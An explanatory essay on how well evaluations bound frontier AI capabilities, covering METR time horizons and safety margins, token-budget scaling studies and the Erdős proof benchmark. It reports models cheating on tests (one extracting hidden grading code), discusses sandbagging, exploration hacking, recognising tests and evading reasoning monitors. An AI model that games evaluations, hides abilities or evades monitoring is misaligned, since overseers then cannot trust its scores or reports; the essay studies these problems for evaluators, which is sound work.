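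METR quantified its margin when it evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months, either by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or by surviving independently of human control. METR estimated that the model completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This task length is called the model's 50% time horizon.

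METR then looked for ways it might have scored the model too harshly. For example, it had counted 14 attempts as failures because the model had cheated. When METR counted successful cheating as legitimate and also dropped seven flawed tasks, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes.

To allow for future progress, METR estimated how quickly the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. It assumed that OpenAI might have had similarly capable models internally 60 days earlier, and took a value near the top of the range of projections. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most reasonable calculations would give less than 20 hours, and judged that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would be below the danger level. Such a model would still fail half of 20-hour tasks, and METR had found that AI agents usually do worse in messy real situations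 than on benchmarks.

The ceiling was about seven times the measured value, a generous margin by the standards of the GPT-4 experiment. It covered ability that the test had missed and improvements in OpenAI's future models, but not an exceptional breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computation, which METR said it couldn't rule out.

The margin also depended on what OpenAI told METR. The 2024 protocol had asked evaluators to declare that they knew of no easy way to get much better results, but an outside evaluator may not know what the developer's staff have discovered. For GPT-5, METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for the developer to answer, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in its results. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to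 improve performance drastically. METR assumed such statements were true and did not verify them independently.

METR (2026) has since checked one worry about these margins, that developers' own coding scaffolds might get much more out of their models than METR's general-purpose ones. It compared them on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 and found no sign that the companies' own products, Claude Code and Codex, did better. This is mildly reassuring about the size of the gap. A harder test would be to give another team several weeks to try to beat METR's scores on the same tasks, as the 2024 guidelines proposed.

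It is hard to say whether the November projection held up. For April 2026, an AI-generated news article under the byline Smith reported a time horizon of about 5.7 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 under METR's standard scoring. That would be well below 13 hours 25 minutes, but the source is weak.

A better-documented result came in June, shortly after the six months were up. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts:

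| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure is within the November projection, and the other two are far above the 20-hour ceiling. METR didn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

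Counting cheating as success raised the estimate by about 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but more than twentyfold for GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later. If METR had based a safety margin on the first model, it would have been far too small for the second.

In January, METR (2026) also moved to a larger set of tasks, with 228 instead of 170 and more than twice as many that take eight hours or longer. Its estimates for older models shifted, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. A safety margin in hours based on the old set therefore doesn't carry over exactly to the new one.

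The new set also has a limit. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The ceiling it had used in November was 20 hours, so METR could not reliably measure a model that crossed it.

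## The view that more testing effort does not by itself set an upper limit

A well-funded test can also fail to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network intended as its hardest hacking test yet, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. UK AISI stressed that the results showed only the minimum the model could do. When a model passes every time, its score can't show how much harder a test it could have passed.

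Evaluators can respond by writing harder tests. METR did so in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. But harder tasks don't help if the evaluators' methods can't draw out an ability the model has.

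### Limits on attackers and limits on the model

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding elicitation" estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. "Generalization-bounding elicitation" estimates the worst the model itself might do when inputs in real use unlock dangerous behaviour.

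A company that sells an AI model for writing code may worry that a criminal customer could get the model to write backdoors, which are hidden ways into software. It may also worry that the model could put backdoors into the company's own code without being asked, even though it did this badly when evaluators told it to try. Evaluators can use similar techniques to test for both dangers, but they have to be better at drawing out the model's ability than the criminal in the first case, and than the model itself in the second.

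How much human adversaries can get out of a model depends mostly on their labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team, a group that plays the part of attackers, with 100 full-time contractors. This team probably has more people, and more skilled ones, than all the likely lone terrorists combined. If it can't get anything dangerous out of the model, a lone terrorist probably can't either. Hiring more or better testers therefore does tighten the upper limit on what human adversaries can do.

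A test result can go out of date when someone publishes a better scaffold or training method. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test with the new method and respond if the model has become more dangerous. If the weights are public, the developer can't take the model back, so its red team would have needed to anticipate before release everything outside researchers might later invent.

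Barnett and Thiergart require evaluators to outdo attackers on every route to harm that attackers could exploit. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a national government. Evaluators also can't easily judge how far they fall short, because governments keep their abilities secret.

A government might not bother with elaborate elicitation if its own hackers could do the job more easily. Barnett and Thiergart find this somewhat reassuring for models that don't significantly exceed human ability, unless the models allow attacks on an unprecedented scale. This reassurance is hard to rely on for cyberattacks, because a model can break into a realistic practice network for less than $200.

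Evaluators can also miss a route to harm because nobody thought of it. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained on genetic data as well as text might notice biological threats that people have overlooked. If evaluators test only for known threats, a larger budget will just give them a more precise score on those threats.

The comparison of labour and skill doesn't work for a model acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, might be much better at using its abilities than evaluators are at eliciting them. So even a red team better than every human attacker could miss something the model can do.

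### Why human demonstrations can fall short

One possible remedy is to fine-tune the model on demonstrations. Evaluators collect examples of people doing the dangerous task well, train the model to imitate them and then measure how well it does on similar tasks. If the model had been holding back, the training would penalise its poor answers. Redwood Research thinks a few examples might be enough to stop a model from holding back, just as a few can stop it from refusing requests.

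Training a model on expert demonstrations does not set an upper limit on what human attackers could do with it if they can train it better than the evaluators did. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a developer may afford only a handful. Someone who stole the model's weights might collect more, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding rather than for copying people. More money would help the evaluators, but their demonstrations would still cover only the attacks they had thought of.

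Human demonstrations have a more basic problem as a limit on what the model might do by itself, because the model's best method may not be a human one. Redwood Research points to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to work like the experts might do worse than one left to its own methods.

Human experts also can't demonstrate a skill that no human has. A model might discover a type of security flaw that nobody knows about. As Barnett and Thiergart put it, "We can't train on examples we don't have." Redwood Research thinks this may become a serious problem only once models are far better than people, because a person can spend a week preparing an answer that the model has to produce in five minutes.

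A model could also imitate the expert faithfully in training and go back to underperforming in the test, because it may be able to tell the two apart. During training on demonstrations, it predicts the next piece of a text that a person wrote, whereas in the test it continues its own text. Developers could make the difference harder to detect by mixing human-written and model-written passages irregularly in the training examples.

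The choice of training tasks matters too. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the rest, which include collusion (secretly cooperating with another AI). If the model holds back only on collusion, the training never penalises it for holding back. The evaluators could train on collusion too, but the model might then learn to collude from the examples, and they wouldn't know whether it could do so before.

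Reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to imitate people, but the model could avoid trying its best strategies, so that training never rewards them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Redwood Research suggests that people could often counter it by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it complied, but this requires someone to think of the strategy.

### Deliberate underperformance and test recognition

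A model that sandbags has to recognise when a good score would be unwelcome and have some reason to hold back. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, suggests that a misaligned model might underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. A person could also instruct a model to underperform.

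Sandbagging would be hard to hide in some subjects. If a model does badly on only a few tasks, those results may look odd next to its other scores. If it does badly on many, the engineers trying to make it better at them may train the behaviour away without knowing it was there. But this protection is weak when nobody knows what score to expect, as in Redwood Research's example of a model's ability to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a monitoring tool. According to the post, the models of its time weren't capable of targeted sandbagging, but models have since become much better at recognising tests.

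In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explained that a model may notice signs of a test, such as inconsistent replies from its tools, artificial data or an obstacle that seems designed to provoke a particular reaction. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. If a model then does what it thinks the evaluator wants, OpenAI may overestimate or underestimate how often it will misbehave in real use.

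The statement drew on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, whose figures appear in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in records of real programming work. In 57% to 84% of the test cases, the models mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested, while they did so in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

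All six models did worse when they thought someone was testing them, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, probably because they often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, and six models is a small sample.

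This test measured whether models *would* respect a warning, not whether they could do something dangerous, so it isn't evidence that they hide abilities. But it shows how a test can give a misleading score even when the model isn't deceiving anyone. A model that similarly misunderstands the purpose of a hacking test may ignore the clue it needs. Evaluators could then run the test a thousand times and get a precise score that is still too low.

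It is difficult to tell from a score alone whether a model has deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged". According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. It also did slightly worse on some biology tests. Thezvi worried about sandbagging, though more on general grounds than because of these scores. A slight drop could easily be random variation. OpenAI still treated the model as having reached its "High" biology threshold.

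### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators can also do a lot of work and still not know which number to report. In June, OpenAI gave METR (2026) good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its own scaffold. METR still got three very different time horizons, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

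METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it.

Each figure depends on a different assumption about such attempts. METR's standard rule, which gives 11.3 hours, treats them as failures, although the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, but finding the answer key doesn't prove that the model could have done the work. Leaving them out gives 71 hours and assumes that the remaining attempts are representative, which they probably aren't, because METR had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

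The choice makes a large difference. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

If METR had run the same tasks many more times, it could have narrowed the range around each figure, but it would still have had three figures. It would have done better to fix the tasks so that the model couldn't cheat, or to state the rules more clearly, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. This also takes time and money, but evaluators have to spend it on changing the test rather than on running it more times.

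The problem may be smaller for some newer models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan found cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan used its own 25 scenarios, so its results don't show that METR would now get a single reliable figure for Astra. METR also warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could make it more worried, because models might have learned to evade detection.

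### What extra effort can still achieve

Thorough testing can still be worth the money, because even an imperfect limit can be much tighter than the one from a cheap test. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous and a cheap test catches 100 of them. Suppose that thorough testing would catch another 70, and that the last 30 have abilities the method can't reveal however much is spent. A model that passes the cheap test has an 11% chance of being dangerous, compared with 3.6% for one that passes the thorough test.

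The extra effort has removed about two-thirds of the remaining risk, so it could easily be worthwhile. But the developer can't reduce the 3.6% by doing more of the same testing.

A test that took a lot of effort can therefore still be invalid because the model misunderstood it or found the answers, while a quick test can be valid for a narrow purpose, such as showing that a model is nowhere near able to do a task. Redwood Research doesn't ask companies to resolve every such difficulty now. It accepts simplifying assumptions if companies state them clearly and justify them well, and some remaining underperformance if the safety margin is large enough to cover it.

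### Telling too little effort from a flawed method

The simplest way to check whether a team has tested a model enough is to add effort and see whether the score rises. Suppose a team gets 30% after a week of work, 45% after a month and 55% after two months. A week clearly wasn't enough, and two months probably wasn't either. If the score stays at 30% throughout, the model may have reached its limit, or the team may be repeating a method that doesn't work.

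Evaluators can test whether a score reflects a real limit or a weakness in the method by changing the method while keeping the amount of effort about the same. They might replace artificial data with realistic data, close a loophole in the grading or use a different kind of training. If the score jumps from 30% to 60%, the old method was holding the score down. If several very different methods all give about 30%, the case for a real limit is stronger, though the methods could still share a weakness.

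If records of ordinary use show that customers regularly get a model to do something it failed to do in the test, without better tools or more computation than the evaluators used, the test is probably flawed. This check is only practical for harmless tasks that need skills similar to those used in an attack, because evaluators shouldn't wait for customers to carry out a real one.

Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests, so a transcript with nothing suspicious in it may be less reassuring than it used to be. Training records might provide some of the missing evidence, and the outside assessors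 OpenAI agreed to embed in November 2026 are due to see some of them.

A more direct check is to train a model to hide an ability and see whether the usual elicitation methods recover it. If they don't, the methods are flawed, however much effort went into them. Recovering the ability is encouraging but limited evidence, because a model that learned to underperform without being deliberately trained to might do so differently. Researchers can also run this experiment only with abilities they already know how to elicit.

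## What larger inference budgets and repeated attempts reveal

Computation is the easiest kind of effort to add to a test, because an evaluator can buy it without hiring specialists or asking the developer for permission. Until recently, adding more brought little benefit. The GPT-4 agents that METR tested, for example, had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* dates the change to about November 2025. Together with Irregular, a company with its own private hacking tests, the institute found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow.

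In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, five UK AISI researchers (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) then looked at whether the same is true outside hacking.

### How the study worked

The main experiment used six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, and five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and general expert knowledge. The researchers added existing UK AISI results from two hacking benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. Only two were tested on all seven benchmarks.

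Every model in the main experiment worked in the same simple scaffold and made five attempts at each task under each of two feedback rules. It could use up to 50 and 100 million tokens per attempt on the hacking benchmarks, and 5 to 30 million on the others. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary so that it could keep working without exceeding the amount of text it can read at once. It could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt instead of one, but a second model ended the attempt if it judged three or more answers in a row to be the same.

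McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their setup simple to find a lower bound on what ordinary, repeatable methods can elicit. A scaffold built for a specific benchmark might have done better.

To find out what a smaller budget would have missed, they noted how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score in each attempt. Call that number κ for attempt *i*, and call the score *s*, which on most of the benchmarks is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise. With *N* attempts, the success rate at a budget of *t* tokens is

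*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *s*ᵢ · **1**(κᵢ ≤ *t*)

The last term equals 1 if attempt *i* had reached its score by *t* tokens, and 0 if it hadn't, so *S*(*t*) is the share of attempts that had succeeded by that point. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Three succeed, after 0.4 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and two fail. An evaluator would report a success rate of 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million.

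### Uneven gains beyond the usual budget

The table compares other evaluators' typical budgets with those in the study. The last column roughly adjusts each gain by dividing it by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
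| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath figure is not very reliable, because the study used only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 percentage points, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

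Extra budget produced very small average gains on software, but evaluators already use large budgets there, so the increase from 7.3 to 10 million tokens was only 37%. Scaled to a tenfold increase, the gain on TerminalBench is nearly as large as the gain on FrontierMath, although this extrapolates far from a small and uncertain measurement. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a companion post to the study, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who picked a budget at the low end of the usual range would have missed most of that gain.

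Outsiders often can't tell where on the curve an evaluator stopped. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources that report results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

HealthBench is an exception. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times larger barely raised them. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or the automatic grader may have failed to detect improvements in their answers. UK AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

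### Curves that were still rising

If a model's success rate is still rising when the token budget runs out, its final score is only a lower limit on what it can do. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its success rate rose over the second half of the budget at a rate of at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on UK AISI's capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

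This standard is easy to meet. The capture-the-flag suite has 71 challenges, and each model attempted each one five times, so two late successes in 355 attempts would be enough. Better evidence is that models solved about 8% of the challenges only when UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

On its hacking tests, the institute found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about five points per doubling, so gaining five more points would mean raising the budget to 100 million tokens, and another five would mean raising it to 200 million. Costs climb quickly for evaluators and attackers alike. If the pattern held, an attacker who could spend eight times as much as the evaluator would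 score about 16 points higher with the same model.

Testing with large token budgets has cost little so far. An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost UK AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 challenges would cost roughly $3,600.

A small token budget understates a model's ability most on long tasks. Using its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. The institute hasn't yet published the full analysis, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. But if the trend is broadly right, a fixed budget gives a model enough tokens for short tasks and cuts it off partway through long ones, which are often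 closer to the harms that evaluators worry about.

UK AISI's network range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. The model has to complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between machines, before it can take data from a protected database. The institute estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions, and readers might have concluded that models couldn't carry out a full attack.

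Of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on this network, three were still making progress at the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off, apparently because it got stuck early. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, also levelled off, probably because it had already done most of the steps. These results are strong evidence that a 10-million-token limit was too low for this task, but one network and five attempts per model are too few to estimate reliably how often models would succeed in general.

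### Newer models get more from a large budget

McFadyen and colleagues also compared successive models on the same tasks. Later models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks that had enough tasks to compare, and they solved them more consistently on every one except HealthBench. They used fewer tokens on four of the six.

On the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models also gained more from each increase in budget once they had begun to succeed. The other three benchmarks showed little sign of this. For most benchmarks the comparison covers only six models, and UK AISI says newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Still, a budget that was nearly large enough to show what last year's model could do may miss much more of what this year's can do.

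The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. UK AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, this was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If task length doubled every five months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one.

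The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it probably extends beyond anything UK AISI had tested. The suite's longest task was 12 hours when the institute published earlier results from it. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the institute keeps the 2.5-million-token cap because it allows comparison with older results, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap is reasonable for tracking a trend, but the capped figure shouldn't be used to argue that a model is below a threshold.

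### Answering more than once

Letting a model submit several answers raised its score on all five main benchmarks. Under one rule, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Under the other, it received oracle feedback, which showed whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). The table shows the improvement from the first answer to the best result.

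| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with oracle feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, models were still finding correct answers after a dozen tries. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, the first three answers produced 90% of the gain.

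Without feedback, most attempts ended because the model kept giving the same answer. This happened in at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third ran out of tokens. A higher token limit would therefore have changed little on the other four benchmarks. But the rule that ended attempts for repetition may have stopped some models before they tried something new.

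An evaluator can also divide the same budget among several fresh attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench. Short attempts work well for questions a model can answer quickly, but they are too short for much of the mathematics and programming. Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

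### Counting successes that nobody could use

All of these methods can also make a model look better than it is. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback, they counted an attempt as solved if any of the answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. If a model gives ten independent answers, each with a 5% chance of being correct, it will pass 40% of the time, but a user who can't tell which answer is right and picks at random will be right only 5% of the time.

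When the researchers counted only the first answer or only the last, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates didn't fall at all on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct solution stayed with it. In a small pilot, having another AI model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

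Oracle feedback raises a similar problem. A thief who can try all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit lock will open it without knowing anything about the code. That is a real success if the lock is in front of him, but not if he has to tell an accomplice the code over the phone and gets only one chance. McFadyen and colleagues left the multiple-choice questions out of Humanity's Last Exam because a model with unlimited tries would eventually guess the right option.

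Whether oracle feedback is fair depends on the harm being tested. A hacker knows when he has got into a computer, so telling the model that it has captured the flag gives it little information that a real attacker would lack. But a novice with ten laboratory procedures can't tell which one works without trying them, and each trial may take weeks and use up materials that are hard to get. Oracle feedback on a biological test could therefore produce a score that greatly overstates what the novice would achieve.

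Grading errors make the problem worse because each additional answer a model submits is another chance to receive a point by mistake. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues compared their automatic grader with two stronger models and found that it had wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, too few to explain the gains.

Their defence of the HealthBench result is less convincing. The researchers argue that the grader's errors, though large, cancel out because it was about as likely to be too generous as too harsh. That works for an average, but not when a single good score out of ten is enough. An answer passed if it scored above 0.38, and the grader's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, an answer that deserved 0.30 would pass 37% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 99% of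 the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because the errors tended to cluster on the same questions, but some of the rise from 50% to 78% may be luck.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, try to correct for this kind of luck. They ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks and asked how well someone could do by always using the best model for each question. Choosing the model with the highest score out of ten favours whichever model got lucky. If all 21 had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the highest score would still average about eight out of ten.

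More runs reduce the bias, so Fowler and colleagues measured how the result changed as they added runs and projected where it would settle. As a check, they also built a statistical model of each question's difficulty and each AI model's strengths. They found that uncorrected accuracy is 1.2% too high on average. The error was much larger on one coding benchmark, where the correction lowered accuracy from 53.6% to 49.1%. Ten runs are few for such a projection, and by their own analysis the simplest version of the method needs about 50. An evaluator choosing between prompts or scaffolds can avoid most of the bias by scoring the winner on fresh runs.

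The claim in the paper's subtitle that benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance" is misleading. The 82% is an average reduction in the error rate, compared with the best single model on each benchmark. Average accuracy rose by about 13 points, from 82.4% to 95.2%. On one coding benchmark, a rise from 97.4% to 100% counts as a 100% reduction in errors.

The 82% reduction in errors requires running all 21 models ten times on every question and having a perfect judge pick out a correct answer. This cost about 55 times as much as using the best single model, even without counting the judge. Running each model once with the same perfect judge cut errors by 66%, so most of the improvement came from having 21 models to choose from. Choosing the right model for each question before seeing any answers would cut errors by 54%. None of these figures estimates how much of a single model's ability an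 ordinary test misses.

### The Erdős problems

A computer can check mathematical proofs, which avoids the difficulty of recognising a correct answer. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used this to test AI models on 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof that the checker accepts is valid even if the previous 99 attempts failed.

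Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test in which five models each got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. The research organisation then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra settled five conjectures. The computation cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

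| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300. Astra solved the first two every time it tried, always for less than the limit, so repeating the original test would probably have produced the same two again. The additional problems seem to have needed both a larger budget and some luck, since other attempts at them failed. But Epoch AI changed several things at once and didn't try every problem equally often, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the budget from that of repetition or the set-up. Epoch AI doesn't count the extra attempts towards the benchmark score.

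A mistake in the original test provides a slightly cleaner comparison. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of an older model, which were about half as high. The attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. The accidental extra budget allowed Astra to disprove problem 1 as well, for $405, but the researchers left this out of the score. Nearly doubling the budget would therefore have raised the score from two to three in a single round of attempts. The comparison still isn't quite fair, because Astra paced its work according to how much money it supposedly had left.

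The extra $200,000 bought three more solutions, at about $67,000 each, although some of the money went on solving the first two problems again. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining problems, solved none of them. An evaluator with a fixed budget would have learned little from most of the attempts, but couldn't have known beforehand which would succeed.

Even five solved problems is not an upper limit on Astra's ability, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, which can take far more work than finding the argument. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the list in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of proofs that OpenAI released that month. The solutions show that more of the problems could be solved, but not that Astra would have solved them with more money.

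### How large a budget is enough

UK AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", at which more computation no longer increases the number of tasks a model can solve. An evaluator would keep doubling the budget until the model solved no additional tasks, then check how the failed attempts ended. If most ran out of tokens, the budget was still too small. If the model kept repeating itself, more tokens probably wouldn't help, though a better scaffold might.

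Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money goes mostly to hopeless attempts. The budget at which it is lowest is a sensible place to stop if the aim is to estimate what an attack would cost.

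The budget with the lowest cost per success can be the wrong place to stop if the aim is to rule out a capability. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attempts that cost $10 each and 60% of attempts that cost $60 each. Each success costs $50 on average at the smaller budget and $100 at the larger one, so an evaluator minimizing cost per success would choose the smaller budget and report 20%. An attacker who gets only one chance before the defenders notice would pay $60 for the higher success rate.

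Evaluators can also set a budget by what an attacker could afford. METR's 2024 rule of spending at least twice what a person would cost leads to much larger budgets than these studies used. If an expert charges $100 an hour, the 20-hour attack on The Last Ones network would cost $2,000, and the model would get at least $4,000. McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of about $80 per attempt for that network. A test that uses many tokens can therefore still be very cheap compared with human labour, and a criminal group that could pay the expert could also pay for far more computation than the evaluators did.

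None of the seven benchmarks tests whether a model can help make biological or chemical weapons. HealthBench is the closest in subject, but its flat curve comes from medical conversations in which the model had no tools, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can search the literature, run biological software and check its designs. Evaluators would have to measure curves on the actual dangerous tasks, and repeat this for each new generation of models.

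Evaluators might save money if they could predict results at large token budgets from results at small ones, which UK AISI is also working on. Researchers could test this on existing results by hiding everything above 10 million tokens, predicting it from the rest, and comparing. Predictions may work fairly well for a large set of tasks of varying difficulty, where success tends to rise steadily with each doubling of the budget. A single long task is harder to predict. On The Last Ones, there were no completed attacks at budgets up to 30 million tokens, so a forecast based on completed attacks would have stayed at zero. Counting how many of the 32 steps a model had finished would have given the forecaster partial progress to extrapolate from.

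## What better scaffolding and expert effort reveal

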